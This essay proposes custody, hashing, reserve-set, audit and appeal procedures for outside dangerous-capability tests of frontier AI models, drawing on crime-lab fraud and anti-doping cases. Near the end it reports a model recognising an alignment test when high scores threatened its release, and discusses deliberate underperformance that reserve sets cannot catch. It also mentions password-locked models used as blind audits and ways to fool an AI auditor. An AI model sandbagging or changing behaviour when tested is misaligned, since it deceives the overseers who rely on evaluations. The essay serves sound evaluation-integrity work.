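Both analysts worked in laboratories with forms, supervisors and case files, and for years their records looked good enough. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General therefore recommended that a supervising chemist review the instrument data for every sample, and that laboratories give both sides in a criminal case every test result. It also recommended that chemists photograph colour tests or have a colleague watch them, because otherwise the chemist's note is the only record to review. In an AI evaluation, the equivalent raw data would be the complete answers and logs from every run, including abandoned ones.

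Raw data can show that somebody skipped a test, but not that the material in the vial was genuine. To check that, an auditor has to retest the original evidence without warning the chemist. The Hinton laboratory's supervisor instead told chemists which samples he would audit, then had them repeat the quick tests while he watched. In 2009, he checked 61 of 23,322 samples.

A useful programme would need to be larger, but it would still be feasible. If 2% of a chemist's results are false, 149 random retests, or about 2% of Dookhan's samples in 2010, have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Sixty-one retests spread evenly over ten chemists would be about six each, and six retests have an 89% chance of missing all the false results. Retests of real cases have an advantage over the blind samples that WADA sends to laboratories, because the chemist has already finished the work and can't take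 special care. But they are impossible once a test has used up the sample, which is why investigators had to leave out 679 residues. AI evaluators don't have this difficulty, because asking a model a question doesn't use it up.

Colleagues suspected both analysts well before any audit exposed them, but the people they told had reasons to keep quiet. The Hinton laboratory received a federal grant, worth about 7% of its state funding, that required it to report serious misconduct. The Inspector General thought that fear of losing the grant might have influenced the laboratory's managers. One chemist took his suspicions to the union, which also represented Dookhan. The Inspector General recommended a confidential way to report misconduct. To avoid these conflicts, the reports would have to go to someone outside the laboratory. The Massachusetts State Police took over the laboratory on 1 July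 2012, and two days later two laboratory employees asked the new director for a private conversation about Dookhan.

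## A custody and dispute procedure for dangerous-capability tests

Each way of running an outside test lets somebody cheat. The arrangements differ in who that is, what trace the cheating leaves, and who else can repeat the test:

| Arrangement | Who holds what | Who could cheat unnoticed | What trace remains | Who can rerun the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator runs the weights | Evaluator has weights and items | Evaluator, by misreporting a private test | Hash of the weights, saved answers | Evaluator; anyone, if weights and items are public |
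| A neutral host runs the test | Host has copies of both | Host | Host's hashes and logs | Host, while it keeps the files |
| The evaluator uses an API | Developer has the weights and receives the items | Developer, by keeping items or switching models | Evaluator's copy of the answers | Evaluator, while the developer keeps the model running |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer has the weights and records | Developer, by hiding records | Evaluator's notes, developer's access logs | Nobody without the developer's consent |
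| Enclave in the developer's data centre | Developer has the weights, evaluator the items | Developer, by attacking its own machine | Signed attestation | Both sides together |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Developer has the weights and sees the items | Developer, by keeping the items or training on them | A proof that anyone can check | Developer |
| Anti-doping laboratory | Laboratory has both bottles | Laboratory staff | Marks, salt, DNA, stored samples | Any accredited laboratory, if urine is left |
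| Crime laboratory | Laboratory has the drugs and the results | The chemist | Raw instrument data | Another laboratory, if enough of the drug is left |

The party best placed to cheat is usually the one with sole control of something nobody else can check. WADA could expose the edits to the Moscow database because it already had another copy, and investigators in Massachusetts could reconstruct hidden test runs because the instruments had stored the data. A good procedure deliberately creates such outside records, most of which can be hashes, before anyone has a reason to alter the originals.

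### Before the test: five commitments

The developer and the evaluator should fix five things before the model sees a scored question, and lodge a hash of each with an outside registrar:

| What they fix | Who commits to it | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint | Developer | Testing one model and selling another, or reporting the best of many |
| The items and answer keys | Evaluator | Changing a question or answer after seeing the result |
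| The tools, such as web access or laboratory software | Both | Testing a weaker product than the one customers get |
| The settings, including prompts, safeguards and computing budget | Both | Choosing the set-up that gives a convenient score |
| The scoring rule and danger threshold | Both, with the answer key kept secret | Deciding afterwards what counts as a pass |

Tools and settings can change a score as much as a change of model can. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in a cyberattack test by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the top of that range. An evaluator who chose the budget after seeing the results could therefore move a model above or below a danger threshold without changing the questions.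 OpenAI recommends describing a score that is still rising as a lower bound.

The scoring rule should also cover cheating, refusals and faulty questions. OpenAI notes that METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers removed successes the model had gained through shortcuts. If the parties only discuss shortcuts after seeing both figures, each will probably prefer the rule that suits it.

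An evaluator can't choose its final prompts before it has tried the model. UK AISI's 2024 *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute writes down its methods, scoring and expected form of results in advance but leaves the final prompts and settings open. Staff tune these on one set of tasks and score the model on another. In a custody procedure, the evaluator can likewise spend the first days tuning on practice items, then lodge a hash of the finished set-up before opening the scored items.

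The evaluator also needs enough items for two sets, one for the test and one for a reserve. It should split them at random, because scores on the two sets can't be meaningfully compared if one set is harder. To prevent rigging, the evaluator first commits to the full list. Each side then chooses a large secret number and publishes its hash. Once both hashes are public, the two sides reveal their numbers and use the sum to shuffle the list. Neither side can control the result, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's.

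The evaluator should hash each item separately, with its own random value, and combine the hashes in pairs as a transparency log does. If the parties later dispute one question out of 200, the evaluator can prove it was on the original list by revealing it and eight hashes, while keeping the other 199 questions secret.

### During the test: two logs

Both sides should keep a log with one line for each question put to the model. Each line records the time, the number of tokens, and a hash of the question and answer joined to a random value. It also includes a hash of the previous line, so deleting or inserting a line changes every later hash. At the end of each day, the two sides compare and sign the hashes of their latest lines.

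The evaluator keeps the full text of the questions and answers, while the developer keeps only the hashes. If the evaluator later edits an answer to change the score, the answer will no longer match the hash in the developer's log. The logs also reveal abandoned runs. If they show 260 scored questions but the report covers 200, the evaluator has to explain the other 60.

When a test runs through an API, the evaluator has to trust the developer to discard the text after hashing it. An enclave is better because the agreed program can write both logs while showing the developer only hashes.

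### After the test: the checkpoint and the reserve

The developer should keep the tested checkpoint and the software that ran it for as long as anyone may object, and preferably for as long as the model is on sale. Storage is cheap, since even a terabyte of weights fits on one disk. The developer can keep the file on its own premises, because the registrar's hash will show whether it later hands over the checkpoint that was tested.

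The rules must also cover cases where the developer can't produce a matching file. A high score should then stand, and a low score should no longer count as evidence that the model is safe. Otherwise, a developer could win a dispute by deleting the file.

Running the first set of questions again on the same checkpoint can expose a faulty set-up or invented answers. The scores won't match exactly if the answers involve some randomness, so the parties should agree beforehand how much difference to accept. A rerun can't reveal that the developer had seen the questions, because a contaminated model will do just as well the second time.

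The evaluator needs the reserve set for that, as the B sample. The Moscow laboratory could tamper with both bottles because it stored both, so the evaluator should encrypt the reserve set and deposit it with another institution. Ideally a different evaluator would run it, because a second team would probably notice errors in the first team's set-up as well as signs of a leak.

### A worked example

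Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses. The model answers 62 correctly, which is above the agreed danger threshold of 50. The developer objects, claiming that the questions had leaked onto the internet and the model had memorised them. A second evaluator opens the reserve, which holds another 100 questions, and the model answers 55 of them correctly.

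The developer points to the 7-point drop as proof of a leak. But two random samples of questions would rarely give identical scores even if nothing had leaked. The standard error of the difference, which is its typical size from chance alone, is

√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100) ≈ 0.070,

or 7 points. The observed gap is therefore about one standard error, and chance would produce a gap at least this large in nearly a third of cases. The two results don't conflict.

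At the usual 5% significance level, a gap has to reach 1.96 standard errors. With 100 questions in each set, the reserve score would have had to be 48 or lower. For a gap of 7 points to count, each set would need about

1.96² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.07² ≈ 380

questions. Even then, if the true gap were 7 points, the test would detect it only half the time. To detect it four times out of five, the evaluator would need about 775 questions per set, which is far more than most teams of specialists could write.

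The parties should have agreed in advance to combine the sets if they don't conflict:

| Set | Correct answers | Score | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 62 of 100 | 62% | 52.5% to 71.5% |
| Reserve | 55 of 100 | 55% | 45.2% to 64.8% |
| Combined | 117 of 200 | 58.5% | 51.7% to 65.3% |

The reserve result alone leaves some doubt about whether the model is over the threshold of 50. The combined result leaves much less, because even the lower end of its range is above 50. The developer's objection has therefore made the finding against it more reliable.

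A threshold of 60 would have been harder to apply. The first score is above it, the reserve and combined scores are below it, and the combined range includes it. Resolving a difference of 1.5 points would take more than 4,000 questions. The rules therefore need to specify which party an unclear result counts against. In a test for weapons knowledge, it seems reasonable to treat the model as over the threshold unless the whole range is below it. That rule will sometimes delay a harmless model, but it gives developers a reason to pay for larger tests.

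If the reserve score had been 40, the gap would have been more than three standard errors. The parties would still have to rule out an unlucky split that left the harder questions in the reserve. To check, they could run both sets on older models that can't have seen either. If those models also did much worse on the reserve, difficulty would be a more likely explanation than a leak. If they did equally well on both, the panel should use the reserve score and treat the first set as leaked.

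A reserve score well above the first score would be more alarming, because a developer that had obtained the first set of questions could have trained its model to fail them.

### Auditing the evaluator with blind models

An outside auditor can check an evaluator as WADA checks its laboratories, by sending it models whose ability is already known:

| Model the auditor sends | What a good evaluator should find | What a wrong result suggests |
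|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model that several evaluators have scored | Roughly the known score | Careless set-up or marking |
| A small model too weak to help with a weapon | A score near guessing | Scoring that exaggerates danger |
| A copy of a capable model, trained to answer badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase | The original model's ability | Failure to draw out hidden abilities |

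The last kind of model is the most valuable, because false reassurance is the worst error in a dangerous-capability test. Making one also creates no new danger, because the auditor starts with a model that people can already download and makes it less helpful.

As with WADA's test samples, the auditor needs to send many models. If an evaluator misses a hidden ability one time in five, the auditor would need to send 14 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one miss. UK AISI estimated that a standard test with some manual work takes one to two weeks, so 14 tests could occupy a team for months. An auditor using blind models can therefore identify a bad evaluator quickly, but needs much longer to identify a mediocre one.

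Keeping the test blind is also difficult. UK AISI uses code names for each company and each testing exercise, which would hide an auditor's model from most of the staff. But the people running the tests might recognise a familiar model from its style or speed. The developer would have to serve the auditor's model through its usual interface.

Random checks of real tests should supplement the blind ones. The auditor can pick finished evaluations, compare the saved answers with the developer's hashes, regrade a sample of them, and rerun some questions on the preserved checkpoint.

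### Who may object, and who must prove what

The developer and the evaluator should both be able to object to a result, and so should the regulator. A timetable could run as follows:

| Working day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator gives the developer its full findings and the logs, and lodges a hash of the unredacted report |
| 5 | Deadline for objections, which must name a specific fault |
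| 12 | The second evaluator reports on the rerun and, if needed, the reserve set |
| 17 | The panel decides |
| 20 | The evaluator publishes its statement |

This is much faster than the 91 days Alexander Legkov waited for a decision from CAS. It is realistic only if the second evaluator has already prepared its machines and the panel members are paid to be on call. The parties should be able to reopen a case if new evidence appears, such as a copy of the questions on a public website.

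A falsely low score will probably go unchallenged, as Yvonne Woods' false reports of "no male DNA" did for years. The auditor should therefore reopen a random share of low scores, perhaps one in ten, without waiting for an objection.

In disputes over high scores, the panel can start from the anti-doping rules on proof, treating the evaluator as the laboratory and the developer as the athlete. Athletes have difficulty finding a laboratory's mistakes. To spare the developer that difficulty, the panel should presume that the evaluator followed the agreed procedure only if the evaluator has passed its recent blind tests and given the developer the logs.

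A developer that relies on a low score to justify a release should have to show that the test was strong enough. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. A model can easily score badly under those conditions. The developer controls them, so it is best placed to prove that they were adequate.

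### Who decides, and whether release waits

A panel of three could decide disputes. Each side would choose one member, and a body that neither side controls would choose the third. All three need clearance to read hazardous questions, and none should have written the test or the standard under dispute. Somebody should also check their public statements before the hearing, to avoid an annulment like the one in Sun Yang's case.

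The panel needs an institution to run it. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police themselves under government supervision. Such a body would have money and technical staff, but it would be a poor judge of objections from the companies it tested if they could also choose its leaders and set its budget. A government or a court would have to appoint the deciding member.

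If the score is over the threshold, release should wait for the panel. A delay of twenty working days hurts a company in a fast-moving market, but the company can recover from a wrongful delay more easily than victims can recover from a weapon. If the score is below the threshold, release can go ahead unless the panel finds strong early evidence of a fault. The exception is open-weight models, which should never be published until the time for objections has passed, because nobody can recall downloaded weights.

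### What the public sees

The evaluator can't publish everything, but it can share more with some readers than with others. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full report and record to the developer and to the body that oversees evaluators. A business that uses the model would learn how it performs in that business's setting, but wouldn't see the developer's trade secrets. The public would get a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. That statement should also include the lodged hashes, the number of runs, and any objections and their outcomes.

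Developers sometimes negotiate the right to withdraw. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that an exit clause can keep adverse findings from the public, leaving only a statement that a review took place. It also warns that arguments over the contents of a public summary can delay publication. Commitments lodged before the test would at least show that a result was missing. The rules could go further and require the evaluator to publish the overall result of any test that reaches the scored questions.

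Redactions should be open to challenge too. The public version should mark each one, give a reason such as security or trade secrets, and state whether a conclusion depends on the missing material. This is stricter than the standard in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which METR could publish without the developers' approval but which omitted some supporting context without marking each omission, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. If the evaluator thinks a redaction goes too far, the panel should read the original and decide. No outside body had this role when Anthropic redacted METR's later assessment. The panel should also set an expiry date, after which readers could check the full report against the hash lodged on day 0.

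### An appeal heard by a model in an enclave

Some disputes might not need a human panel. A scheme proposed in 2026 puts an open-weight language model inside an enclave as the auditor. Both sides sign a plan that fixes the questions, the code and the permitted output, which can be a single yes or no. If the auditor flags something, the flagged party has a set time to appeal, either by correcting the data so that the flag disappears or by proposing a second question whose answer explains the flag. For example, a suspicious reference to a public figure might turn out to be the internal name of a product. A public log records every appeal, including failed ones.

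The scheme's designers argue that every wrong flag can be disproved by some fact, so a wrongly flagged party will have exonerating evidence and a rightly flagged party won't. This is plausible when the flag results from a misunderstood name, because the flagged party knows the explanation and can produce a document that supports it.

In a dangerous-capability test, the developer may be unable to produce evidence that would clear its model. If the model scores too high because the answer key contains mistakes, the evaluator has the evidence and the developer isn't allowed to see it. An athlete is in the same position if the laboratory testing their sample skipped a cleaning step. Sometimes nobody has the evidence, because a log was never kept or somebody destroyed the sample. And if the accusation is that a model can help make a weapon, no single document can show that it can't. The developer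 can only offer more failed attempts to get that help from the model, and those might mean that its staff didn't try hard enough.

A guilty party may also be able to win an appeal. A small change that makes a flag disappear could be an honest correction or an attempt to fool the auditor. Because the auditor is an open-weight model, a cheat can try thousands of changes on a private copy and submit only the one that works. The public log, which is meant to expose cheats through their failed appeals, would then have no failures to show. The designers recognise this risk for hidden instructions to the model, and suggest choosing the auditor at random from several models. That would make cheating harder, though a change that fools one model may fool others.

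The designers also think that a good appeals process lets the auditor flag possible violations more readily. Suppose the auditor examines 1,000 records, of which 10 show real violations, and catches nearly all of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, or about 99 records. If nine in ten of those wrongly flagged can clear themselves on appeal, about 10 false accusations remain, so about half of the remaining accusations are false. Appeals help a great deal, but the panel still couldn't treat a failed appeal as proof of guilt.

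The scheme would work best for narrow factual questions, such as whether a disputed item appears in the developer's training data. The enclave could search the data and return yes or no without showing the item to the developer or the data to the evaluator. A human panel should interpret the answer.

### What European and American rules provide

Existing rules cover parts of this procedure, mostly access and security:

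| | EU Code of Practice | European Commission's own evaluations | US framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | No | Yes, with fines | No |
| Access | Enough for the test, including internals and the least-protected version where appropriate | Up to the weights and everything employees can reach | Up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners |
| Protection of the test | No storing or analysis of questions and answers without permission | The Commission can have logging switched off | The benchmark is classified |
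| Disagreement | No procedure for a disputed outside test score | At least 21 days to reply in a case that may lead to a fine | One official sets the standard and applies it |

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to use independent outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already judged safe, or they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. They also promise evaluators adequate computing power and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Charnock and colleagues criticise the Code for calling for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice.

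The Code is more specific about custody. Signatories keep a register of every device that stores an unreleased model's weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and use enclaves "as appropriate". They report a theft of weights within five days of learning that their model was involved. The ban on storing an evaluator's questions and answers would probably, or at least arguably, cover the hashes in a developer's log, so the evaluator should permit the hashes in writing. The Code also requires signatories to keep descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model reaches the market, but this requirement does not cover the checkpoint needed to repeat the test.

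The Commission has stronger powers. Under *Article 92*, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to settle whether a company has complied with the law when its documents don't, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to the weights, the source code and the machines that run the model. The Commission can also make the developer disable any logging that could record this access, "to the extent necessary" to protect the evaluation. Switching off all logging would protect the questions well, but the developer would have no record if it later disputed an answer. A log of hashes would be a sensible compromise.

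Developers get some say over who tests them. They can send the Commission written reasons why an appointed expert isn't independent, and the Commission must consider any contracts the expert had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. But the Commission will remove an expert on a developer's complaint only if the proof is "manifest" and "unequivocal", which is very hard for a developer to show without access to the expert's accounts.

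Companies have fuller rights of reply in cases that may end in a fine. After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the company has at least 21 days to answer and can ask for the file. Outside lawyers and technical experts can read unredacted documents in the file if they promise not to show them to the company. A dispute panel could use the same method, letting an independent specialist examine secret test questions on the developer's behalf. The Commission can also keep a model off the market before a case opens if it sees an urgent risk of serious harm and initial evidence that a company has broken the law.

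These powers are new. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also wanted a dedicated whistleblower channel, where a developer's employees could report a switched model or a copied test.

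The American framework is narrower. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409 creates a classified benchmark for cyberattack abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks the developers of those models for early access.

Classification protects the questions better than any contract could, but it prevents outsiders from checking them. The Federation objects to giving one official both jobs, because no outsider could catch errors. A developer that thought the benchmark had misjudged its model would have to persuade the person who set the standard. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and don't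 depend on developers for money, though they do depend on the government. The assessors would provide a second opinion, but federal agencies would still make the final decision, and the proposal gives developers no way to appeal it.

### Whether companies act on the findings

Even a perfect test is of little use if nobody responds to its findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from governments, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models, including 211 adverse ones that might point to a safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. Developers gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%) of the 179 adverse findings that met the study's standard for significant risk.

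A company counted as responding only if it announced a specific fix, such as a new safeguard, and linked it to the finding. Some companies may have fixed problems quietly, perhaps because describing the fix would help attackers. The 86% therefore measures what outsiders can confirm, and the share of findings that companies ignored could be much lower. But when a company fixes a problem quietly, customers still can't tell whether a known danger remains.

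The study found a documented government policy response to just 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The procedure should therefore continue after the panel's decision. If a model is over the threshold, the developer should have a fixed time either to describe its fix, at least confidentially to the regulator, or to explain why it won't make one. The evaluator should then test any new version with questions the developer hasn't seen. The public statement can report whether the fix worked without describing it. The Belfer Center similarly recommends formal arrangements for response, repair, verification and follow-up, drawing on oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

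### Where the comparison with sport and crime laboratories breaks

Sending a second copy of a model's weights to another institution makes tampering harder, just as sending an athlete's B bottle to a second laboratory does. But the weights, unlike the bottle, are worth stealing, and a second copy gives thieves another place to steal them from. The developer should therefore keep the only full copy of the checkpoint, with just its hash held elsewhere. The weakness of this arrangement is that the evaluator depends on the developer to produce the file, whereas a second laboratory already has the bottle.

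A laboratory can use the same chemical test on thousands of athletes, but an evaluator can't safely reuse a question that a developer has seen, because the developer can train its next model on it. An evaluator that tested six models a year through APIs, with 100 new questions for each first set and another 100 for each reserve, would need 1,200 new questions a year. Opening the reserve only after an objection would save some of them, and running it in an enclave might save most. The developer should pay to replace any reserve that its objection exposes. Otherwise, it could exhaust the evaluator's supply by objecting every time.

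The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) can publish the salt level in a bobsledder's urine and explain in detail why it believed one expert over another. If a panel published its reasons for accepting an answer about making a virus more infectious, it might spread the knowledge being tested, so its public decision would have to leave out the main evidence. Specialists with security clearance could read the full version, but there are few of them, and many have worked for the developers, the evaluators or the government.

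Unlike the amount of a drug in a urine sample, a model's measured ability depends on the tester's budget, tools and prompts, so two competent evaluators can get different scores from the same checkpoint without either making a mistake. A panel can decide whether an evaluator followed the agreed set-up, but not whether criminals with more money would get better results from the model.

The most serious difference is that a model may change its behaviour when it recognises a test. OpenAI describes an Apollo Research experiment in which GPT-5.5 had reason to expect that high scores might block its release or lead developers to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it had recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the samples in versions without that threat.

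A reserve set can't detect deliberate underperformance. A model that deliberately does badly on the first 100 questions will probably do equally badly on the second 100. The scores will be similar, the hashes will match and both logs will be in order. To find the hidden ability, the evaluator would have to examine the model's activations or fine-tune the model on similar tasks, which requires deeper access than an ordinary API provides.
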